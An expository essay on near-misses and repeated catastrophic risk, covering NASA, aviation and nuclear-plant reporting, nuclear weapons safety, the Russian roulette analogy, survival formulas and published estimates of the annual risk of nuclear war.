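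The shuttle's design requirements did not allow foam to hit it either, but foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which investigators had usable pictures. NASA gradually began treating the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam dented the base of a booster. It came from the same part of the tank as the piece that later hit Columbia. Managers asked for a study and kept flying. When engineers saw the strike on Columbia, they asked for satellite or telescope pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The accident board drew on Vaughan's work and concluded that the causes of the Challenger accident had never gone away. NASA had fixed the joint, but it still took each safe landing as evidence that the damage was harmless.

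Organisations can get better at recognising near-misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. When the agency's leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project, staff were more likely to recognise near-misses instead of counting them as successes. This is a correlation, and leaders may stress safety just after an accident, when everyone is more alert anyway. But in experiments by the same researchers, brief reminders about accountability made NASA managers and MBA students look at near-misses more critically. Tinsley (2023) blames failures to learn on basic psychology as well as bad leadership.

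### Confidential reporting in aviation

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but had no way of warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

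The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to this accident. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report anything that worried them, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots would not confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA analysts remove names and other identifying details, publish the reports in a database, and send alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA does not fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, if it involved no crime or accident. The system has collected more than two million reports.

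Flying has become much safer since then. No American airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger between February 2009 and January 2025. It is hard to say how much reporting contributed, since airlines also introduced devices that warn pilots of nearby terrain and other aircraft. The reports are voluntary, so they cannot measure how often something happens. Bennett nevertheless credits the study of incidents and accidents with considerable success in aviation and anaesthesia. Medicine as a whole has done less well. Woodier (2023), in a doctoral thesis on patient safety, suggests this may be because hospitals manage near-misses differently from other safety-critical industries.

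Even airlines learn from only some near-misses. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007, comparing their accident rates with earlier accidents and near-misses. Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near-misses without a clear sign of danger. The laboratory experiments would lead us to expect this pattern, and here it appears in real companies with a lot to lose.

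The crash that ended the long safe period shows the same weakness. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators later found that helicopters and airliners there had come within about 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times in just over three years. The FAA had not acted on this pattern, although the data existed.

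Whether people report a near-miss depends partly on how dangerous it looked and how safe they feel speaking up. Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, studied this among staff who give radiation treatment to cancer patients. Psychological safety, the shared belief that colleagues will not punish someone for speaking up, made more difference to reporting the closer an incident had come to harming a patient. Fear is therefore most likely to suppress the most valuable reports, those of incidents that came closest to causing harm.

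### Scoring precursors at nuclear power plants

The American nuclear power industry also failed to pass on a warning before a serious accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators, misled by their instruments, shut off the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and someone noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that had designed the plant urged his employer to warn other operators, but his memo never left the company. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a plant by the same designer, made the same mistake at nearly full power, and about half the reactor core melted.

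The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that year. A precursor is an event that could have led to a serious accident. The law requires plants to report certain failures. Analysts enter whatever broke or was out of service into a computer model of the plant and calculate the event's escalation probability, which is the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the core would have been damaged. They count an event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

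Scoring directly addresses the bias in the experiments, because a plant saved by luck gets the same bad score as one damaged after the same failures. The regulator can also compare incidents at different plants and look for trends, and it found that precursors became rarer during the 2010s.

The programme can only assess problems that someone has reported. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure. Staff had seen acid deposits there for years and become used to them, a pattern known as the normalization of deviance. The regulator had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to let it run until February. Analysts later put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which made the incident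 the worst precursor in many years. Good scoring of precursors had not prevented staff from becoming used to the deposits, even though the industry's most famous ignored warning had come from the same plant.

### What nuclear forces have changed

Bennett suggests that aviation and anaesthesia were able to learn because they have many near-misses to study, the outcomes are easy to identify, and few people are trying to cause harm. Both American programmes also put somebody outside the organisation in charge of the evidence. Nuclear forces meet these conditions best for accidents with their own weapons and worst for crises with an adversary.

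The most thorough improvements are in bomb design. In 1968, after the crash near Thule and an earlier one in Spain, the United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert, and the Pentagon set a limit of one in a million on the chance that a weapon in an accident would cause a nuclear explosion. Engineers at Sandia met this limit with two kinds of part. A "strong link" is a switch that closes only when it receives a particular pattern of electrical pulses, which a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the bomb needs to explode, designed to fail in a fire before the heat can defeat the strong link. The strong link addresses the short circuit that Parker Jones had worried about after Goldsboro.

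The first bomb with the full design did not enter service until 1977, 16 years after Goldsboro, and the military kept older weapons because replacing them cost money. In September 1980 a B-52 carrying several of these older weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. For about three hours, only a strong wind kept the flames away from the warheads. Although avoiding a worse accident had clearly depended on chance, the air force did not take the type of missile involved off alert bombers until 1990, almost ten years later.

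Locks on weapons have a similar history. In 1960 a congressional delegation visiting Europe saw allied fighters loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks (permissive action links) for the weapons in Europe. These locks make unauthorised use much harder, but only if people use them properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the air force kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force has denied this.

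After the Cuban missile crisis, in which important messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive, the two governments opened a hotline in August 1963. They used it in the 1967 Middle East war to explain what their fleets were doing. NORAD built a separate facility for testing its software after the false alarm of 1979. Russia and the United States responded to the Norwegian rocket scare by agreeing to set up a joint centre in Moscow for sharing early-warning data. They signed the final agreement in 2000 but never opened the centre.

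Secrecy has limited what even insiders could learn. Drollette (2023), in *Near-misses, close calls, and early warnings*, reports Schlosser's view that the true number of American weapons accidents is probably in the hundreds. Some of the declassified reports Schlosser obtained describe accidents that shocked safety engineers at Sandia. If the people who design safeguards learn of failures late, their organisation resembles the airline industry before 1976, when one company's warning did not reach another.

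Nuclear forces have also punished people who brought up problems. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm, and he thought they were embarrassed because influential people had designed the faulty system. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American major training for missile duty, asked how he could be sure a launch order came from a sane president, and the air force discharged him. In 2014 the air force suspended nearly half the launch officers at Malmstrom air base in Montana for cheating on proficiency tests or failing to report it. The secretary of the air force blamed a climate of fear in which officers believed they needed perfect scores, and officers in such a climate are unlikely to report their own near-misses.

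The American record therefore partly supports the premise. Near-misses led to changes that made an accidental explosion less likely, though often many years late. There is much less evidence of learning about false alarms in a crisis, where each government would have to tell an adversary about its own failures. There is also much less evidence about the smaller nuclear powers. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two countries had a military hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately, and India acknowledged the launch only two days later. India's inquiry blamed three officers for departing from procedure, and the government dismissed them.

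## Repeated risk and the comparison with Russian roulette

Even armed forces that learn from their near-misses run some risk every year. In Russian roulette, a player loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at their own head. The chance of surviving one turn is five in six, but someone who plays once a day has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving a month. People who favour the luck reading often compare nuclear deterrence to this game, because a risk that one would probably survive once becomes large when it is repeated.

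The engineer Martin Hellman gave the argument its fullest form in the 1980s. In *Nuclear War*, he compares revolvers with two, six and 600 chambers. With 600 chambers and one pull a day, the player has only about a 5 per cent chance of dying in the first month and might live for several years, but would eventually die. In Hellman's version, the trigger is pulled whenever the superpowers back opposite sides in a small war, a warning computer fails, or someone who guards nuclear weapons gets drunk.

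### The survival formula

Let *p* be the annual risk, and suppose that it never changes. The chance of getting through one year without the catastrophe is 1 − *p*. To get through two years, the world has to survive the first and then the second, so the chance is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). After *n* years it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table gives this chance of survival for three annual risks.

| Annual risk | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
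|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |

Over short periods, the total risk is roughly the annual risk multiplied by the number of years, so a 1 per cent annual risk comes to about 10 per cent over a decade. Over a century, multiplying would give 100 per cent, but the true figure is 63 per cent, because each year's risk applies only if the world has avoided catastrophe in all the earlier years. Baum and colleagues use a continuous version of the formula, 1 − e^(−λ*t*), for the chance of at least one nuclear war in *t* years at a constant rate λ. For small risks, it gives almost the same answers as the year-by-year calculation.

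Published versions of this calculation sometimes contain mistakes. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), which criticises the roulette argument, says that a 1 per cent risk every 40 years becomes a 99 per cent risk over 8,000 years. For those 200 rounds, the formula gives about 87 per cent.

### Why the risk has to be stated per year

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" because it makes no sense without a stated period. If two people both say 10 per cent, but one means the next decade and the other the next century, they may not notice that their estimates of the annual risk differ by a factor of ten.

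To make small annual percentages easier to picture, Hellman converts them into a "time horizon", which is one divided by the annual risk. An annual risk of 0.1 per cent has a horizon of 1,000 years. Although that is far longer than anyone lives, his *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a handout for Stanford students, calculates that a child born today would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear war at that level of risk, if the war killed most people. The child would run about the same risk by skydiving twice a week, or by living in a town surrounded by 1,000 nuclear power plants that each met the design limit of one catastrophic failure in a million years. Hellman suspects that most people would want a horizon of at least 10,000 years. He warns that a 1,000-year horizon is not a prediction that the world will last 1,000 years, because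 the risk changes.

The same conversion can express annual risks as pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette. A risk of 1 in 500 a year comes to about 15 per cent over an 80-year life, which Hellman, in *Rethinking National Security*, describes as close to the one-in-six risk of a single pull. He equates a risk of 1 per cent a year with one pull about every fifteen years. The formula gives about eighteen, but the comparison is only rough.

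### Whether one round affects the next

A player who spins the cylinder before every pull has a one in six chance of dying each time, however many pulls they have already survived. Surviving does not make the gun safer, and it does not make the player "due" to die. Thinking that a death is due is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance will make up for a run of one result with a run of the other. Talk of luck running out encourages this mistake because it implies that luck is a supply that people use up. *The reason we haven’t had nuclear disasters isn’t careful planning. It’s luck*, from the American anti-nuclear group Nukewatch, describes reliance on nuclear weapons as a bet that "our luck won't run out". If the annual risk is a constant 1 per cent, the chance of getting through the 82nd year is 99 per cent, the same as in the first.

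If the player does not spin the cylinder again after each pull, the pulls are no longer independent. The chance of dying rises from one in six to one in five, then one in four, and a player who survives five pulls is certain to die on the sixth. A warning system that nobody maintains might also become more dangerous over time.

The main objection in The Strategist is that human affairs are more like loaded dice than coin flips. The probability of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because it had been so high in 1962. A purely accidental war might fit the coin-flip model, but wars that people choose do not, because people react to what has just happened.

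This is right about 1963, but one crisis can also make the next more dangerous. The failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 humiliated Kennedy and, as Hellman notes, increased the pressure on him to invade Cuba when the United States discovered Soviet missiles there the following year.

The objection also does less damage to the arithmetic than it seems to. If the risk differs from year to year, the chance of surviving *n* years is

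(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*),

where each *p* is the risk in that year given everything that has happened before it. This holds whether or not the years are independent. Uneven risk makes little difference either, as long as the total is the same. Suppose one year in 20 is a crisis year with a 5 per cent risk and the other 19 are calm, at 0.2 per cent each. The chance of getting through all 20 is 91.5 per cent. With the same total risk spread evenly, it is 91.6 per cent. What would matter is a lasting change, in which each crisis left the world permanently safer or permanently more dangerous.

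### A risk that falls

In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) concludes that nuclear war is inevitable "on our current path". He is right if the annual risk *p* stays constant and above zero, because the chance of avoiding war for *n* years, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls towards zero as *n* grows. But if the risk keeps falling fast enough, nuclear war may never happen.

Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent for the first decade and halves at the start of each later decade. The annual risks add up to 10 percentage points in the first decade, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, and the total never exceeds 20, however long this continues. The chance of never having the catastrophe is about 82 per cent. If the risk falls smoothly within each decade instead of in steps, the chance is about 86 per cent.

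There is some chance of permanent survival if the yearly risks add up to a finite sum and no single year is certain to bring disaster. For a small yearly risk *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the chance of surviving every year is roughly e^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of all the yearly risks. If *S* grows without limit, that chance is zero.

The Strategist quotes an example from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and each year's risk is 80 per cent of the previous year's, the probability that nuclear war ever happens is only 5 per cent. If the risk instead halved every year, that probability would be under 2 per cent, even though the annual risk would never reach zero, as campaigners for abolition sometimes object.

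*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) showed that cutting the annual risk by the same proportion every year keeps the probability that war ever happens below 1, whatever the starting risk. If the cuts themselves shrink at a constant rate, war eventually becomes certain. For example, if the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and falls by 20 per cent in the first year, 10 per cent in the second, 5 per cent in the third, and so on, it never drops below about 0.65 per cent a year. That leaves roughly an even chance of a century without war. Shrinking cuts seem the more realistic danger, since the easiest safeguards usually come first.

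Catastrophe can be mathematically inevitable even if the annual risk keeps falling. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the chance of surviving a million years would still be about 87 per cent. Whether a catastrophe is inevitable therefore matters much less than how much risk accumulates over the next century or two. If the halving in the earlier example stopped after 50 years, leaving a constant risk of about 1 in 3,200 a year, war would also be inevitable eventually, but the risk would be only about 3 per cent a century.

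Hellman argued in the 1980s that freezing the superpowers' arsenals, or cutting them from 50,000 warheads to 25,000, would leave nuclear war just as inevitable. But a treaty that halved the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise the chance of surviving a century from 37 to 61 per cent. Delaying a war by several generations would be worth a great deal to the people who lived in that time, and would give them longer to reduce the risk further.

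### An unknown number of bullets

Players of Russian roulette know how many chambers are loaded, but people disagree about the equivalent odds for nuclear weapons. Even the men who managed the Cuban missile crisis disagreed. Hellman cites Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war were between one in three and even, and that of his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who put them at one in 100. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, said they had not thought there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange. The world would have less than a 2 per cent chance of surviving ten such crises if the odds of war in each were one in three, and a 90 per cent chance if they were one in 100. Hellman puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war in such a crisis above 10 per cent, partly because the Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedoes and the battlefield weapons in Cuba.

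In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he accepts that nobody can tell an annual risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, but he thinks it is possible to rule out much higher and much lower figures. That uncertainty matters over long periods, because the chance of surviving a century is 37 per cent at an annual risk of 1 per cent and 13 per cent at 2 per cent.

The analogy also leaves out the effect of not knowing the risk. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent, so that the average is 1 per cent. The chance of surviving a century is then about 53 per cent, the average of 90 per cent in the safer case and 15 per cent in the other. The 1 per cent row of the table gives only 37 per cent. People who put a single best guess into the formula will therefore overstate the long-run danger if they are very unsure of the guess.

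The analogy also depends on the bullet always killing the player, who then can't be more careful next time. The Strategist points out that Kennedy's estimate did not necessarily refer to unlimited nuclear war, and that an accidental war might stay limited and lead governments to take more care afterwards. A limited nuclear war could still kill millions of people, but there would be survivors who could change the policy.

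### Why ruin differs from an ordinary loss

A gambler can recover from most losses with later wins, but not from losing everything, because there is nothing left to bet. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published a rule for how much of one's money to stake when the odds are favourable. For a bet that doubles the stake or loses it, with probability *q* of winning, the rule is to stake the fraction 2*q* − 1 of one's money. Over many bets, this makes wealth grow faster than staking any other fixed fraction.

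Scott Alexander applied the rule to technology in "Kelly Bets on Civilization", a 2023 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can guess a coin flip correctly 75 per cent of the time. Staking everything on each flip gives the highest average, about $7,600 after five flips, but also a 76 per cent chance of ending with nothing. The average is high only because a lucky minority end up with $32,000. Under Kelly's rule, the gambler stakes half the money each time. The median result after five flips is then about $2,500, and the gambler always has something left to bet.

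Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets, and that society should take nearly all of them. Replying to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he agrees that the campaign against nuclear power did great harm by keeping the world dependent on fossil fuels. He thinks society could have recovered from one or two more accidents like Chernobyl. But he thinks betting on a technology that could destroy the world, as he believes AI could, risks everything. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, some will go badly and the others will more than make up for it. If they try ten that each have an even chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024.

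Some readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that Kelly's rule suits only people who value each doubling of their money equally. Someone who valued every dollar equally should stake everything each time. This is correct, but few people value humanity's survival that way, accepting near-certain extinction for a small chance of a vast future. A more serious problem is that the rule forbids staking everything at any odds short of certainty. Taken literally, it would have forbidden the first vaccination, which had a tiny chance of producing a disease that killed everyone. Alexander acknowledges this and says people should sometimes take such bets. The rule therefore explains why ruin needs separate treatment, but it doesn't establish what risk of ruin is acceptable.

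Another reader reversed the argument, saying that refusing a technology altogether is what stakes everything, because refusal leaves no middle way, whereas people can pursue a technology in small steps and stop if it goes badly. Taking small steps helps only if a failed step does limited damage that people notice in time. Refusal is also usually easier to reverse than extinction.

But refusing a technology can also carry a risk of ruin. Suppose that a civilisation faces an annual risk of destruction of 0.2 per cent, and that a new technology would cut this to 0.05 per cent but has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the civilisation at the start. Refusing it gives a better chance of survival over periods shorter than about 34 years. Over a century, the chance of survival is 90 per cent with the technology and 82 per cent without it. If waiting ten years would halve the initial danger, then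 waiting would be better over the century than either accepting the technology immediately or refusing it. These figures are invented, and the best choice depends on them, so the rule "never bet everything" is not enough to decide such cases.

### Better odds and fewer rounds

A player can make Russian roulette less deadly by adding empty chambers or by pulling the trigger less often. The equivalents for nuclear weapons are making each incident less likely to escalate and having fewer incidents, which in theory work equally well. Baum and colleagues describe Hellman's model, which divides the path to war into four factors: how often events occur that could start a crisis like the one over Cuba, the probability that such an event becomes a crisis, the probability that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the probability that this use grows into full-scale war. In this model,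 halving any one factor halves the risk of full-scale war.

Playing fewer rounds reduces the risk even when nobody knows the odds. Ending airborne alert in 1968 removed the danger of crashes on those flights, whether a crash had a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a bomb. To improve the odds instead, Sandia's engineers had to be sure that their new switches would hold in almost any accident.

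People can also respond to better odds by playing more often. If a hotline halves the chance that a crisis ends in war, but leaders who trust it get into twice as many crises, the annual risk is unchanged. In this way, the overconfidence Pelopidas describes could cancel out the benefit of real improvements.

The best option would be to stop playing, and Hellman writes that the only way to survive pistol roulette is "to put down the gun". By this he means that governments should give up what he calls the mentality of war, which is a much vaguer remedy than his analogy suggests. He argues that disarmament alone would not be enough, because governments that had destroyed every nuclear weapon would still know how to build more and would be under great pressure to do so in a war.

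A state cannot end the repeated risk by itself. The Strategist warns that one-sided disarmament could embolden aggressors, making a bad outcome more likely. One of Alexander's readers makes a similar point about AI, saying that a gambler can always walk out of a casino, but a developer who gives up a dangerous project still faces the risk that someone else will finish it. A state that disarms alone takes fewer risks itself, but it may make the risks that others take more dangerous. The argument for taking fewer risks is therefore strongest for steps that a state can take alone without weakening its deterrent, such as ending risky flights, and for agreements that bind everyone involved.

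### The analogy in politics

Politicians and campaigners have used the argument from repeated risk for decades, often with more confidence than the mathematics justifies. According to The Strategist, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow declared in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty", and Helen Caldicott, who campaigned for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s, used the same phrase about the build-up of weapons. For war to be even 99 per cent likely within ten years, the annual risk would have to be about 37 per cent, which is roughly the risk Kennedy saw in the missile crisis.

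António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a more careful claim to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 2022. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Tenth Review Conference of the Parties*, Guterres (2022) said, "We have been extraordinarily lucky so far. But luck is not a strategy." Earlier in the speech he had credited "a combination of commitment, judgment and luck", which is compatible with the view that near-misses show safety. When the members met again in April 2026, he did not mention luck. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Eleventh Review Conference of the Parties*, he said the only reason the world had not fallen into the abyss was that "leaders stood together and said: enough". Both speeches called for disarmament, so he evidently thinks either account of the past supports it.

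His remark about strategy holds up better than Snow's certainty because it makes no forecast. A government that has survived one dangerous year still needs a reason to accept the next, and the roulette analogy shows why survival alone is not enough, though NASA's managers treated it as enough with the O-rings. The analogy does little to answer someone who thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is one in a million. That person can accept the formula, calculate a risk of 1 in 10,000 over a century of deterrence, and see no need to hurry. Changing their mind would require evidence about the annual risk, which the analogy doesn't provide.

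## What the years without nuclear war say about the annual risk

The long run of years without a nuclear war limits how high the average annual risk can have been. The worst near-misses in those years also set a lower limit, provided that historians can agree on how dangerous they were. A wide range of estimates fits between these limits.

### Working backwards from 81 years

The survival formula can also be used to test an assumed annual risk, by calculating how likely that risk would have made 81 years without nuclear war. At an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of such a run is 92 per cent. At 1 per cent it is 44 per cent, and at 5 per cent it is less than 2 per cent. Anyone who thinks the risk has averaged 5 per cent must therefore believe that something very unlikely has happened, while an average of 1 per cent would have required only about as much luck as winning a coin toss.

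Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are about 59 times as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 5 per cent, which is strong evidence for the lower figure. They are only about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. A person who began by thinking those two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 68 per cent. The world would have to go about 330 years without a nuclear war for that record to be 20 times as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent.

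Statisticians often summarise a record like this with a 95 per cent upper bound, the annual risk at which so long a run would have had only a 5 per cent chance. For 81 years it is

1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6 per cent.

The bound depends on the starting year. Hellman starts in about 1960 because he thinks there were too few weapons before then for deterrence in the present sense, and the 66 years since then give a bound of 4.4 per cent. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) counted only the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when the warning systems they studied were in place. Their bound was 8 per cent, and they conceded that many readers would find it too high to be much use as a test.

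Many people make a single best estimate with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century. After *n* trials in which something has never happened, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). For 81 years without nuclear war, this gives an annual risk of 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent.

Laplace's rule assumes that, before seeing the record, a person considers every annual risk from zero to 100 per cent equally likely. Nobody believes this, since it makes a risk above 50 per cent a year as likely as one below. A person could instead start by giving equal probability to three ranges, 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, 0.1 to 1 per cent, and 1 to 10 per cent, and spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale within each. The 81 years without nuclear war then cut the probability of the top range from a third to about 7 per cent and raise the other two to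 roughly 53 and 40 per cent. The average estimate becomes about 0.3 per cent, a quarter of Laplace's figure, entirely because of the different starting assumptions.

### Why the number of near-misses cancels out

Knowing that there were dozens of near-misses adds almost nothing by itself to the evidence from a single run of years without nuclear war.

Suppose that every incident has the same escalation probability *q*, and that at the start every value of *q* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* incidents that did not end in war, the probability density of *q* is

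(*n* + 1)(1 − *q*)^*n*,

and its mean is 1/(*n* + 2), as in Laplace's rule. Barrett and colleagues use this formula for steps in the path to war that have never occurred. Multiplying the mean by the number of incidents per year gives an estimate of the annual risk.

The Chatham House list has 13 incidents. The mean escalation probability is then 1/15, or 6.7 per cent. Over 81 years, 13 incidents come to 0.16 a year, and the product is about 1.1 per cent a year. The list that Baum and colleagues compiled has 59. The mean falls to 1/61, or 1.6 per cent, but the rate rises to 0.73 a year, and the product is about 1.2 per cent. (Their list stops in early 2018. Over its own 72 years the product is 1.3 per cent.)

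One list is more than four times as long as the other, yet they give nearly the same answer. In general, the estimate is

(*n*/81) × 1/(*n* + 2),

which is close to 1/81 whenever *n* is large. A list of 1,000 incidents would also give about 1.2 per cent. Each extra incident makes near-misses look more frequent, but because it ended harmlessly, it also makes the average near-miss look safer.

People on both sides of the debate tend to use only half of this calculation. Some argue that war must be likely because there have been dozens of near-misses, but they ignore the fact that these ended harmlessly. Others expect the next near-miss to end harmlessly because dozens already have, without considering how often near-misses occur.

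Barrett and colleagues found the same effect in their model of false alarms. When they assumed fewer alarms, the estimated risk fell less than proportionally, because fewer harmless alarms meant less evidence that the safeguards worked. This reasoning is right if past alarms turn out to have been rarer than people thought, but it doesn't apply if a government makes alarms rarer from now on. The past alarms would still count as tests of the safeguards, so halving the number of future alarms would halve the risk they cause.

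### How far each incident got

The number of incidents cancels out because the formula treats them all as equally dangerous. The near-misses become much more informative once people can say how close each one came to nuclear war.

Even one dangerous incident is evidence that the annual risk of nuclear war has averaged more than one in a million. If the risk were one in a million per year, it would add up to about 1 in 12,000 over 81 years, and the escalation probabilities of all the near-misses, including the submarine B-59, the two U-2 flights of 27 October 1962 and every false alarm, could total no more than that. A single incident with a 1 in 500 chance of causing war would put the average annual risk at about 1 in 40,000, or about 25 times one in a million. It is hard to examine the Cuban missile crisis in detail and conclude that the danger was as small as 1 in 12,000. This argument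 applies to the average since 1945, so the risk today could still be lower.

One can estimate how close false alarms came to causing a launch from how many safeguards each got past. Suppose a country has four safeguards in a row, the last of which is the head of government's decision not to fire. In 50 years it has 1,000 false alarms. A hundred pass the first safeguard, ten pass the second, and one passes the third and reaches the head of government, who does not fire. Each of the first three safeguards let through a tenth of the alarms that reached it, so a reasonable guess is that the last would too. The expected number of launches is then 0.1 in 50 years, which is a risk of about 0.2 per cent a year.

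A second country also has 1,000 false alarms in 50 years, but only ten pass the first safeguard and none passes the second. If one alarm in 100 passes each safeguard, the expected number of launches is 0.00001 in 50 years. Both countries have had 1,000 alarms and no war, so only the number of safeguards that the alarms passed shows that the first country is in much more danger.

From 1977 to 1983, according to Barrett and colleagues, American warning sensors triggered between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences a year, about 1,000 in all. Six of these alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference, the stage that includes a briefing to the president. About one alarm in 170 therefore passed the first stage. If the same fraction passed the second, a false alarm would reach the president about once in 200 years, but six cases are too few to confirm that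 fraction. The formula with the uniform starting assumption puts the second-stage fraction at one in eight, so a false alarm would reach the president about every nine years. NORAD stopped releasing these figures in the mid-1980s, so outsiders cannot narrow the range with newer data.

Extrapolating from one safeguard to the next also works only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that ten of the first country's 1,000 alarms come during a severe crisis, when half of all alarms pass each safeguard. About 104 alarms would then pass the first safeguard and 12 the second, almost the same as before. But the expected number of launches would rise from 0.1 to about 0.7, and the ten crisis alarms would account for most of that total. An analyst who saw only the first two stages would have no reason to suspect the increase.

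American procedures allowed safeguards to weaken together. Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that warnings from any two of these justified a high-confidence report of an attack. In a crisis, strategic intelligence would already count as one warning, so a false alarm from one type of sensor could have been enough to justify such a report. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it. Figures from calm years are therefore a poor guide to false alarms during a crisis, which matter most.

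### Published estimates

Hellman made one of the first numerical estimates in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), and explains the steps in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He considered only a crisis over Cuba that grows into a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. He found three events in the 50 years from 1960 that could have started a crisis over Cuba: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the plan for an American missile defence system in eastern Europe. Three events in 50 years is a rate of 6 per cent a year, and one of the three led to a crisis, so he put the probability of a Cuban crisis at 2 per cent a year.

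He had no cases to count for the remaining steps, so he guessed. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, and the chance that the first use leads to full-scale war also at 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplying the estimates for all the steps gives a 0.02 to 0.5 per cent chance of full-scale war each year.

Hellman calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every other cause of nuclear war, but that holds only if his other numbers are right. Replacing his 10 to 50 per cent for first use with McGeorge Bundy's estimate of 1 in 100 for the missile crisis would lower the range to between 0.002 and 0.01 per cent. Baum and colleagues add that Hellman should also have given ranges for his first two steps, since he might have found one starting event or five if history had gone slightly differently. In 2022 Hellman wrote that the war in Ukraine had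 raised the risk from one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette every fifteen years to one every year. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe over three years of war would be 42 per cent, so getting through them would be only weak evidence that he was wrong.

Barrett and colleagues estimated a different risk, that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They listed the combinations of events that could lead to a launch, gave each a range of probabilities, and ran 10,000 simulations that drew values from those ranges. They put the annual probability of a crisis between the two countries at up to 6 per cent, most likely 2 per cent, and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They took the rate of false alarms from American figures for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that the Russian system worked in much the same way.

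The median estimate was 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. The median fell to 0.3 per cent on the assumption that no leader would ever launch in response to an alarm in calm times. Crises account for roughly half of the risk in the model, although they take up very little of the time.

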